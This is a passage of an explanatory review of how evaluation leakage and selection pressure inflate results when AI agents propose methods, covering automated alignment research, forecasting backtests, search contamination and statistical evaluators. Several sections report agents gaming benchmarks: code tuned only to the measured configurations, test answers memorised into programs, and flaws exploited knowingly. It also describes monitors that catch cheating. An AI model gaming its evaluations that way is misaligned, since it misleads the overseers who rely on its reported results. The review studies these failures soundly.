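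Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore a poor estimate of how the method would do on new data. Tasks the agents had not optimised for provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the score of the human-tuned methods. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The researchers kept each method fixed but adjusted its settings for the new tasks, so these scores still reflect some selection.

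The gains did not carry over to production. One of the agents' methods, applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. They suspect that their way of extracting the strong model's own preferences was too crude, and they tried only one. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

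On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and it skipped the weak teacher altogether. Anthropic disqualified such entries. Researchers often try to catch methods that rely on such patterns by testing them on problems from a different source or a harder range, but some of these methods scored well there too because the patterns still held. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets, not just on a shifted version of the old one.

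### Putting the evaluator out of reach

Two of the same researchers changed the design in a follow-up that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours.

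The agents submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never see the test examples. A separate evaluator runs the model on three to five benchmarks and returns the scores, which the agents use to choose their next method. Another benchmark is held out. The agents' instructions never mention it, and the operating system blocks access to its data. A different model reads each method's code before the code runs and rejects methods that use benchmark data.

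For all ten failures, the method that scored best in the search also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues took the leading methods from the search and picked the one that did best on the held-out benchmark for further testing. From then on they treated that benchmark as validation data. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. They had not used its results to select any methods. On Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

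The design does not remove selection from the scores the agents could see. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' best result is too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. This matters for their comparison with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose methods and could not revise a proposal after seeing its score. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, against 20% for the human proposals. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several searches, while the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

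In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought that model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 could see the Petri score and was optimising it directly. Because the 65% is the best of many such attempts, it is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment.

After the main runs, a monitor read the agents' records and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. None of these became a reported result. The two Anthropic studies differ in task, model and rules as well as in the evaluator, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from isolating the data.

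### Does the proposer have to be trying to cheat?

No prompt in Gallego's study asked a model to game the test, and Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone produced the gaming, "without requiring intent". The loop keeps any change that raises the measured score. A change that speeds up the measured case but slows down everything else therefore counts as much as one that speeds up every case, and it is often easier to find.

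The best example is a program that multiplies numbers in a form used in cryptography. Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to use small lookup tables. On the measured configurations, which use the routine three times per thread, the new program ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The held-out configuration uses it fifteen times per thread, so the tables overflowed the processor's fastest storage and the program ran at 0.34 times the original speed. No part of the code is specific to one configuration, and the model's recorded reasoning over ten rounds contains no mention of the held-out configuration.

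Selection can produce false findings even when the proposer has no aims. Of the 39 methods flagged in the study by Chen and colleagues, 26 were unchanged methods that an agent re-ran to try for a higher score by chance. A script that trained the same model several times and kept the best score would raise its score in the same way.

Other cases are less innocent, because the models had information about which inputs counted. Opus described degree 2 as "the benchmark case" when it wrote its fast path, and GPT-5.5 justified one shortcut on the grounds that the benchmark sizes were already known. Gallego's results show that gaming can happen without anyone asking for it, but they don't rule out a contribution from the models' own tendencies.

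There is evidence that those habits matter. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave two coding agents the same task, instructions and budget. The agents had to write a program that recognises which verses of the Quran appear in an error-prone speech transcript, keeping only changes that improved the score. The error of OpenAI's Codex was about ten times lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Code, largely because Codex wrote the answers to particular test recordings into its program. Its three final programs each contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's three contained none. The same selection rule thus led to memorisation with only one of the agents, although Codex also ran more experiments.

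Askarbekuly and colleagues then added a held-out test set, told both agents about it, stopped showing them the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The memorisation stopped, but because they made all four changes at once, it is unclear which was responsible. Codex identified and separated verses in the held-out recordings better than Claude Code did, so its memorising had not taken the place of a good general method.

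Agents also take shortcuts that they recognise as shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted flaw that they could exploit or ignore. Exploiting it raised the public test score but did not improve performance on new data. Two language-model judges found that the agents exploited such flaws in 57.1% of runs. In the runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time. This awareness does not necessarily mean that the agents intended to deceive. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, usually presented the shortcut as a successful strategy.

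Telling agents not to use shortcuts has had mixed results. When Prasad and colleagues added a rule that warned against leakage and similar shortcuts, the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of the drop came from GPT-5.4. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary experiments with other research tasks, agents rarely gamed the score when the instructions explicitly forbade it. The two studies used different models and tasks. In the first, the shortcuts were also part of the data the agents had to model, which makes it harder to tell a clever method from a forbidden one.

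A rule can also fail even when the model obeys it. The description of Gallego's polynomial task forbade writing the degree into the program as a fixed value. Opus's winning program complied by reading the degree from its input each time it ran, but it took the fast path whenever the degree was 2.

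## What happens when the model has already seen the data?

If the proposer is a language model whose training text covers the test period, its weights can contain the test outcomes before the evaluator returns any feedback. Its backtest results can then reflect memory as well as skill. Restricting access to the price file doesn't prevent this, because the model has already learned the outcomes. The feedback-bit bound doesn't apply either, because its proof assumes that the first candidate is independent of the test data.

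In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) show how strong this memory can be. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data runs to December 2023, only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares up by as much as 318%, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a backtest had shown the model the loan headline and asked for a forecast, the same answer would have counted as a good prediction.

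Gao and colleagues repeated the question for many companies and dates and measured how much probability the model put on "up" or "down" instead of "unknown". The average was well above zero throughout the training period and fell almost to zero right after it. They then had the model rate news headlines as good or bad for a company's stock. Each step up in the rating predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect was 0.067 points larger, or about a third, where the model's recall was one standard deviation stronger. For headlines from 2024, recall made no detectable difference, although a small effect could go undetected in one year of data.

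### Results before and after the cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on Nasdaq-100 shares over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. All five ran on GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023. The market rose by about 13.5% in both periods, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one. Their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above the risk-free rate by its volatility, fell by 51% to 62%.

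The comparison has only one period on each side of the cutoff, so it can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of changes in the market. Li and colleagues therefore also altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. The inputs evidently had little influence, but a fixed opinion that Nvidia is a good company would produce the same pattern without any memory of particular dates.

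A cleaner design gives the same questions to two models with different training cutoffs. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasting questions about the last quarter of 2024. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, with training data up to about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions about events after both cutoffs, DeepSeek had no advantage (0.23 against GPT-5.1's 0.21), so its better score for 2024 probably came from having read about the events.

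Results don't always get worse after the cutoff. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) is a counterexample to *Profit Mirage*. In it, signals that language models extracted from analysts' reports were stronger after the models' cutoffs than in the full sample. The later period was less than a year long, so this could be due to chance, but it is consistent with Gao and colleagues' view that the size of the bias depends on the model, the prompt and the quantity being forecast.

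Published cutoff dates are also only approximate. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o about a meeting between Biden and Xi in November 2023, a month after its stated cutoff. It failed to identify the meeting until they told it that its cutoff was November, and then it gave the correct date. The date may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or counting only events after the model's release.

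*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) goes further, using 42 questions about a Middle East conflict that began after every tested model had been trained. Each question is set at a point in the conflict, and the models received only news published by then. Such a test is hard to contaminate, but it can cover only the short period since the newest model's training cutoff.

### Can a model set its memory aside?

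Developers who want to use older data often tell the model to ignore what happened later. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this by telling nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 when answering 477 questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the models' scores on events in their training data and events outside it. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because the training data contained so much about elections.

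The models' written reasoning didn't reveal their remaining knowledge of later events. About 98% of the transcripts mentioned nothing after the date in the instruction. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events slightly less often than the others, yet had a larger gap in Brier score (0.097 against 0.067). An evaluator that checks for look-ahead by reading the reasoning would therefore miss most of it.

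Another approach is to hide the names and dates. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated Chinese stock market, replacing them with codes but leaving returns and other numerical signals intact. In one test, the model Step-3.5-Flash saw only a list of shares and the state of its account. It traded when the list had real names but kept its money in cash when the list had codes. When ten models tried to identify the share and the date behind the codes, the best succeeded only 1.5% of the time, even with five guesses at the share and about a week of leeway on the date.

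Hiding the names changed the model's reasons much more than its returns. With real names it wrote about defensive blue-chip companies, whereas with codes it wrote about numerical rankings. But when it could use research tools, its median return was −2.1% with names and −1.8% without. A model can evidently know a company's reputation without knowing what its shares did the next month. This result comes from one model over short periods, and few other studies have made the comparison. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) presents a trading system that uses anonymised data, but it includes no run with real names, so it can't show whether anonymising the data made a difference.

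In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) instead try to remove the effect of the model's memory. For each trading decision, they run the model on two prompts. One contains the financial data. The other contains none and encourages the model to recall how the share performed. The method then lowers the probability of words that the memory prompt makes likely, and lowers it more on dates where the model is unusually confident.

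In tests with five small models and five large American companies, the method's largest correction cut one model's average return for 2010 to 2020 by 67%. Results for 2025 hardly changed for the three larger models, which suggests that the method mainly removed the effect of memory.

The same study found that leakage distorted the models' rankings less than their returns. Across eleven models, the ranking on 2010 to 2020 data had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking on 2025 data before the correction and 0.85 after it. A contaminated backtest may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but inflate returns far too much for an evaluator that accepts any strategy above a fixed return.

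### Models trained only on the past

The most direct solution is to train a model that has never seen the test period. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of yearly models, each made by training the previous year's model on one more year of text. A follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), tested whether such models could name the winners of five US presidential elections. The versions trained only on text from before each election got none right.

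In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Teaching such models to follow instructions can reintroduce knowledge from after the cutoff, because present-day people or models usually write the training examples. To limit this, Yan and colleagues had a modern model write questions and answers from each year's web pages, and kept only those made up of words from the source page and basic connecting words.

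The models then rated 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares. When each year's headlines went to a model trained only on earlier years, a portfolio that bought shares with good headlines and bet against those with bad ones had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the ratio was 3.65. In the same comparison, the ratio for PIT-4B, a larger series by another group, rose from 3.37 to 3.52, and the much weaker ChronoGPT showed no consistent gain.

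By this measure, look-ahead accounted for about an eighth of the DatedGPT result, whereas the agents in *Profit Mirage* lost at least half their returns. The dated models have only 1.3 billion parameters and probably memorise far less than GPT-4o. Memory may also help less with rating a single headline than with running a whole portfolio. The DatedGPT figure is a more reliable measure of leakage because both ratings covered the same headlines and market days, but it may be too low for large models.

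Memory can also make forecasts worse. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that models' forecasts differed most from market prices when the models confidently misremembered related facts. Models that recognised their ignorance did better. A model's score on past events may therefore understate its skill if it recalls the period poorly.

### Looking up the answer

A model that doesn't remember an outcome may find it online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined three of Perplexity's search agents on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test, with answers, from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. In some logs, an agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found.

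When Han and colleagues blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. This is the best estimate of the effect, since it compares the same questions with and without the source. Comparing contaminated questions with clean ones gave mixed results, with no advantage for the contaminated ones on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Over a whole test, a 15% drop on 3% of the questions changes the score by half a percentage point at most. But Han and colleagues looked only for copies on Hugging Face, so the true share of contaminated questions is probably higher.

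Search does much more damage to forecasting tests, because ordinary news pages contain the answers. Evaluators usually restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked these date filters on about 390 questions:

| Questions with at least one page that... | Google | DuckDuckGo |
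|---|---|---|
| contained major information from after the date | 71% | 81% |
| gave the answer directly | 41% | 55% |

One question, dated 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date. An omission could also reveal an answer, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 mentioned no war.

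El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on 93 questions from 2025, after the forecasting model's cutoff. The model's Brier score was 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks and 0.242 with leak-free pages, about the same as with no pages. They chose questions for which the search returned at least one direct answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

Filtering out pages with later information doesn't remove every leak. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the results limited to before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently. The pages may have been old, but later events had probably influenced how the search engine ranked them. The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. If a 2025 test includes the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100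 until 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before then.

### When the judge is related to the proposer

A language model used as the evaluator can have memorised the same data as the proposer and can share its habits. Developers often train a new model on text written by an older one, and may then use the older model, or another from the same family, to judge the new one's answers. The judge tends to favour answers that resemble its own, a problem researchers call preference leakage. This can happen even when the proposer has no access to the test answers, because its training has already made its answers similar to the judge's.

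Kamitani and Shirakawa give an example from a reanalysis of brain-imaging work in which they took part. The method translated brain activity into the features that CLIP, an image-recognition model, uses to describe pictures, then generated images from those features. The images differed substantially from what people had seen. Yet a test that used the same CLIP features to pick the right picture out of two succeeded about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A direct comparison of pixels performed near chance.

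If the judge sees the result before it rates the method, an experiment that worked is likely to look better designed, so the rating partly reflects the result. An evaluator that then requires both a good result and a good method counts the same outcome twice.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence of this in people. For *SoundnessBench*, they extracted research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and removed the results. For 327 proposals, they had two ratings of whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis, one from the conference reviewers, who had read the whole paper, and one from an expert who saw only the proposal. Their published percentages imply that the reviewers rated 119 of the proposals sound and the experts 86. The reviewers' knowledge of the results may explain the difference, but so may the paper's fuller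 account of the methods.

### Why grading one's own work adds no evidence

The data-processing inequality also applies to an agent that writes a report from its data and then grades the report. A verdict based on the report alone can contain no more information about the truth than the data did. If a noise signal scores 2.5 in the report and a grader calls that score impressive, the reader's only evidence is still the 2.5, even if the same report receives ten favourable grades.

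Grading can still be useful. A grader that catches an arithmetic mistake helps the reader recover information that the data contained all along.

The limit applies only when the verdict depends solely on the report. A grader that reruns the program on new inputs, takes a fresh measurement or passes a proof to a proof checker adds independent information. A second model may also supply relevant information that the first lacked, such as the maximum speed of a processor. It adds much less if it was trained on the same text and misses the same things. If it has memorized the test outcome, its verdict may be correct about the past but is not evidence that the candidate will work on new data.

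### Wrong approvals without leakage

Model judges also approve bad ideas they have never seen. Ho and colleagues asked twelve models to judge all 1,099 proposals in their benchmark. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the proposals that reviewers had rated sound and 74.0% of those rated unsound. An approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which makes it very weak evidence that a proposal is sound. GPT-5.4, the model that best distinguished sound proposals from unsound ones, approved 75% of the former and 35% of the latter, a ratio of about 2.1.

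Memory of the published papers is unlikely to explain why the models approved unsound proposals. Ho and colleagues tested models on 2026 submissions, which were too recent to be in their training data. The models wrongly approved 77.5% of the unsound proposals, slightly more than the 73.9% on the full set, whereas the rate should have fallen if memory had caused the errors. Hiding method names and other identifying phrases changed the results by only about one percentage point. Preference for a related model's writing is also an unlikely cause, because the proposals kept close to the wording of the submitted papers.

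The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that experts judged unsound after seeing only the proposal, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't explain the errors either.

The models respond to obvious flaws. When Ho and colleagues paired the hypotheses of 100 sound proposals with badly mismatched experiments, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But it approved proposals with subtler flaws. Telling the models to reject anything not clearly strong cut their approval of unsound proposals to 19.9% on average, but they then approved only 36.2% of the sound ones. If half of all proposals were unsound, about 45% of those approved under the ordinary instructions would be unsound, and about 35% under the strict ones. An evaluator that relies on such a model would approve many unsound proposals even if its developers had closed every leak.

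## Who sets the number of false admissions, the proposer or the evaluator?

Most of the experiments described so far changed only the proposer, or changed the proposer and the evaluator together, so they can't show how much each contributes to the errors. Qu and colleagues varied the two separately, running three proposers against four evaluators, first in an invented market where they had decided which candidates were real, and then on ten years of Chinese share prices.

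Their candidates are investment factors. A factor ranks shares by some characteristic, such as how much their prices have fluctuated lately, on the theory that shares near the top will do better than those near the bottom. An investor who trusts the factor buys the top fifth and bets against the bottom fifth. To test a factor, Qu and colleagues compute the correlation between each day's ranking and the ranking of the next day's returns. The long-run average of this correlation is the factor's edge, which is zero for a useless factor.

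Even a good factor's daily correlation averages only 0.02 or 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. An average over 60 trading days therefore has a standard error of about 0.015, so a useless factor can easily look good by luck. Over 500 days the standard error falls to about 0.005.

### Three proposers and four evaluators

The simplest proposer is a script that goes through families of factors, such as momentum or volatility, in a fixed order. The second is a bandit, a standard algorithm that submits more factors from families with recent successes. The third is a language model, which also chooses which families to search but can read a description of each family and the reasons earlier factors were dropped.

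All four evaluators judge a factor only on results from after its submission. The frozen evaluator, which no proposer can alter, adds up evidence daily and sets a bar that allows for both the daily readings and the number of candidates. The other three imitate common shortcuts:

- The peeking evaluator repeats a 5% test every day after the first 60 and admits the factor the first time it passes.
- The relaxed evaluator measures evidence as the frozen one does, but lowers the bar as a factor gets older.
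- The third has no test and admits every factor after 126 trading days.

### A market with known answers

The invented market had four families, in which 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the factors were real at the start. Proposers submitted four factors every 21 days for 1,260 days, or about 240 in all. These are the false admissions per submission, averaged over five runs, with a range where the two language models differed:

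| Evaluator | Script | Bandit | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Peeking | 0.314 | 0.300 | 0.315–0.318 |
| Relaxed | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.263–0.271 |
| No test | 0.838 | 0.848 | 0.836–0.839 |

The evaluator accounts for nearly all of the variation in the number of false admissions. Under the three looser evaluators, between 75% and 95% of admitted factors were false. The peeking evaluator had a nominal error rate of 5%, but the false factors it admitted made up 31.4% of all submissions. Because some submissions were real factors, it admitted at least that share of the null candidates.

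The frozen evaluator admitted no false factors but still admitted real ones, at about the same rate for all three proposers. It ended with roughly 0.095 useful factors per submission, compared with 0.042 for the script with no test. The design exaggerates this advantage, because every admission, true or false, lowered the share of real factors among the family's later candidates, so an evaluator that admitted everything soon had few real factors left to find. The same rule limits how much a clever proposer can gain by concentrating on the best family, which may be partly why the three proposers did equally well.

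Qu and colleagues also tested a proposer that cheats by resubmitting rejected factors under new names. Compared with an honest script, it raised false admissions per submission from 0.314 to 0.341 under the peeking evaluator and from 0.272 to 0.281 under the relaxed one, an increase of less than a tenth in each case. False admissions stayed at zero under the frozen evaluator.

### Why the proposer can be ignored

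The zero is close to what theory predicts. *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) considers a scientist who tests many drugs at once and gives more patients to the promising ones. The evidence for each drug is measured with an e-value, a quantity whose average is at most one if the drug does nothing. That remains true however the scientist chooses which drug to test next or when to stop, provided the choice uses only past results. The limit on the FDR therefore holds for any such way of choosing, even if several competing laboratories make the choices.

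An earlier method based on p-values lacks this property. Favouring promising drugs makes their p-values depend on one another, so the method has to run at a level of about 0.9% to guarantee an FDR of 5%. Xu and colleagues' method still doesn't guarantee that the search finds anything, because the number of true discoveries depends on which drugs the scientist tests and how strong their effects are.

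The same pattern appears in simulated biology experiments. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *CADS*, had language models choose genes to test for their importance to a cancer cell line. Across 18 combinations of three models, two prompts and three kinds of feedback, an e-value rule made no false discoveries. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for limiting the FDR, had error rates of 13% to 63% on the same data. The simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the e-value rule made only a few discoveries per run, and a tenth of the readings carried an upward error that the e-value rule allowed for and the standard procedure did not.

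### Ten years of Chinese shares

For the real market, Qu and colleagues used the members of the CSI 500, an index of Chinese companies, from 2015 to August 2026. Each run, which they call a campaign, started between 2016 and 2019 and lasted seven to ten years. The main comparison used four families: momentum, short-term reversal, volatility and liquidity.

Nobody knows the true edge of a real factor, so they counted an admission as false if the factor's average daily correlation from submission to the end of the campaign was below 0.015. The table gives the average number of false admissions per campaign, out of all admissions:

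| Evaluator | Script | Bandit | Language model (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 11.7 of 215 | 9.4 of 261 | 11.7 of 257 |
| Peeking | 86.2 of 313 | 38.4 of 343 | 37.4 of 355 |
| Relaxed | 105.2 of 322 | 51.0 of 328 | 43.5 of 331 |
| No test | 196.0 of 398 | 189.8 of 398 | 78.0 of 398 |

With every proposer, the looser evaluators admitted more false factors than the frozen one. They admitted 7 to 17 times as many when the script was the proposer, and 3 to 7 times as many when Gemini was.

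Still, the proposer mattered much more here than in the invented market. With no test, replacing the script with Gemini cut false admissions from 196 to 78. Keeping the script and adding the peeking test cut them slightly less, to 86.

Gemini proposed better factors than the script. Without a test, about 49% of the script's admissions were false, compared with 20% of Gemini's. The rate was 32% for DeepSeek and 42% for GPT, so Gemini's results overstate how well language models do in general. Under the frozen evaluator these differences nearly disappeared, with the three models producing 11.7 to 13.3 false admissions per campaign.

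### What counts as false

The size of the frozen evaluator's advantage depends heavily on the definition of a false admission. For one thing, the label covers the whole period since submission, including the days whose results got the factor admitted. A lucky streak that fooled the evaluator therefore also helps the factor pass as true. This favours an evaluator that takes a long time to decide, as the frozen one does. Qu and colleagues checked by judging each factor only on the days after its admission. They also compared each factor with the edge its family needs to cover trading costs:

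| An admission is false if its average edge is... | Script: frozen | Script: other three | Gemini: frozen | Gemini: other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.015 since submission | 11.7 | 86.2–196.0 | 11.7 | 37.4–78.0 |
| below 0.015 since admission | 17.6 | 91.2–195.6 | 15.8 | 41.5–77.0 |
| below its family's break-even since submission | 96.0 | 180.4–276.2 | 111.7 | 152.9–185.3 |
| below zero since submission | 0 | 10.8–90.8 | 0 | 1.2–15.5 |

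When only the days after admission are counted, the frozen evaluator's advantage is 5- to 11-fold with the script and 2.6- to 4.9-fold with Gemini. These are better headline figures than the originals because they exclude the evidence the evaluator used to decide on admission.

Against the break-even edge, the advantage is only two- to threefold with the script and 1.4- to 1.7-fold with Gemini. The break-even edge is the daily cost of trading divided by the return that one unit of edge brings in:

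break-even edge = 2 × cost per trade × daily turnover / 0.018

Trading costs 0.15% of the amount traded. A liquidity factor ranks shares in much the same order from day to day, so it needs an edge of only 0.012. Short-term reversal, which buys shares that have just fallen, replaces about 44% of its holdings every day, so it needs 0.074. The frozen evaluator admitted many reversal factors that predicted returns, but not well enough to cover the cost of daily trading. By this measure, 45% of its admissions with the script were false.

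The last row is closest to the frozen evaluator's guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of admissions have no edge at all. None of its admitted factors had a negative average. The peeking evaluator doesn't look bad by this standard either. With the script, only 10.8 of its 313 admissions, or 3.5%, had a negative average. A factor with zero edge has an even chance of a positive average, so the true share of useless factors may be about twice that. Most of the peeking evaluator's 86 false admissions were factors with a small positive edge, which a test for any edge is supposed to admit.

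The large ratios on real data therefore mostly measure how well each evaluator keeps out weak factors. The evidence about useless factors comes from the invented market.

### Leakage or just a weak test?

Only the peeking evaluator leaks in the sense used here, because when it stops testing depends on the results so far. The evaluator with no test uses no outcomes, so none can leak. The relaxed evaluator lowers its threshold on a schedule that depends on a factor's age, regardless of the factor's results. These last two are bad rules that don't leak, yet they admitted about as many false factors as the peeking evaluator, or more. The experiment therefore compares valid evaluation with several kinds of invalid evaluation, only one of which is leakage.

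It also leaves out the kind of leakage that produced the composite signal. Every evaluator used only results from after submission, so no proposer could tune a factor to the data used to judge it, unless the proposer was a language model whose training data already included those results.

To see what a careful evaluator could do without special methods, Qu and colleagues added a patient one. It tests each factor once, 500 trading days after submission, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the factors tested so far. With the script it compares as follows:

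| False admissions per campaign | Frozen | Patient | Peeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four families | 11.7 | 16.4 | 86.2 |
| Nine families | 9.8 | 41.4 | 127.3 |

On four families, the patient evaluator removed most of the peeking evaluator's errors, probably mainly because it tested each factor once instead of daily. Leakage therefore probably caused most of the peeking evaluator's excess errors. The longer wait was not the reason, because a version that tested after 250 days had 16.6 false admissions. The correction for multiple tests was probably not the main reason either. It becomes more lenient as more factors pass, and with about 208 of roughly 330 passing, it tightened the 5% level only to about 3%. Qu and colleagues didn't run a single uncorrected test, which would have settled the question.

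The nine-family search added the value, size, quality, growth and investment families, and many of their factors have edges around 0.01. After 500 days, an edge of 0.01 is nearly two standard errors above zero, so a good test for any edge will often detect it. The frozen evaluator has a higher threshold, which excludes most of these factors. Its fourfold advantage over the patient evaluator therefore comes from being stricter, since both are valid tests of a zero edge. Testing whether the edge exceeded 0.015 would probably have let the patient evaluator eliminate much of the difference.

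In a study of self-improving agents, a weak rule for accepting revisions did more damage than leakage. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) had small language models solve mathematics problems while a separate language model suggested one revision to their prompt each round. The weak rule accepted any revision that raised the score on a set of 40 practice problems, which stayed the same every round. When exactly one large improvement was available, this rule accepted about three revisions per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not improve the score on a separate set of 120 problems. Two statistical tests, one with a fixed sample size and one that can stop at any time, each accepted only the real improvement.

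Both tests also reused the 40 problems, so the leak remained, but a revision now had to gain more than the point or two that luck could produce. ZayxShawn expects the result to hold for other proposers, but tried only one.

### Could the language models have remembered the market?

The frozen evaluator's guarantee doesn't cover a proposer that already knows what happens after submission, as a language model replaying 2016 to 2026 may. To look for signs of this, Qu and colleagues split the candidates by whether the proposer submitted them before or after the start of 2020, and compared how many useful factors each proposer found. The figures are differences per 100 submissions:

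| | Before 2020 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini minus bandit | +2.6 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek minus bandit | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| GPT minus bandit | +2.5 | −5.4 |
| Gemini minus script | +0.9 | +8.8 |
| DeepSeek minus script | +2.8 | +9.7 |
| GPT minus script | +0.8 | +5.0 |

They argue that a model with memories of the period should gain most after 2020, when several families stopped working in this market, and point out that all three models instead lost their lead over the bandit. But the bandit learns as a campaign goes on, so the models' lead over it would shrink with or without memory. Their lead over the script, which doesn't learn, grew, and either memory or learning from earlier results could explain that growth.

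The choice of date doesn't help much either. The families that stopped working in 2020 were value, quality and growth, and the four-family search used for this comparison included none of them. The models' training data may also cover much of both periods. A split at a model's training cutoff would be a better test.

If the models had memorized the market's history, their false-admission counts are probably too low. They would propose factors that had done well, and those factors would be labeled true because the labels are based on the same years. In live use, Gemini with a loose evaluator might then admit more false factors per campaign than the 37 to 78 counted. The frozen evaluator's results with the script don't have this problem.

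### How far the results reach

Each average on real data covers four start years with five runs each, but these twenty campaigns are far from independent. The runs differ in which factors the proposers drew, but they all use the same share prices, and the four start years share most of their data. The small differences between runs are therefore weak evidence of how the evaluators would compare in another country or decade.

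Qu and colleagues ran only one language model, Gemini, with the peeking and relaxed evaluators, and only on four families. They ran the other two language models with the frozen evaluator and with no test. They applied the patient evaluator to the factors submitted during the frozen evaluator's campaigns instead of running new campaigns for it. This matters little for the script, whose proposals depend little on verdicts, but a bandit or a language model might have proposed different factors if it had received the patient evaluator's verdicts.

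### What a better proposer adds

With the frozen evaluator, the choice of proposer affected the number of useful factors much more than the number of false ones. On four families, the script ended with 40 useful factors per 100 submissions, and the bandit and Gemini with 47 each. On nine families, the script ended with 25, the bandit with 36 and Gemini with 38. All three language models beat the script in both searches, but on nine families GPT did worse than the bandit in every start year.

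Crediting a proposer with every discovery it suggested would overstate its value, because random proposals also lead to some discoveries. In the gene experiments by Chen, Shao and colleagues, a system that used the model Qwen made 2.95 true discoveries per run, 2.15 of them genes that Qwen had proposed. When random genes replaced Qwen's proposals, the same system made 2.60. Qwen's net contribution was 0.35, too small to distinguish from zero. A system that used a fixed ranking of genes by their importance in other cell lines, and no language model, made 12.65.

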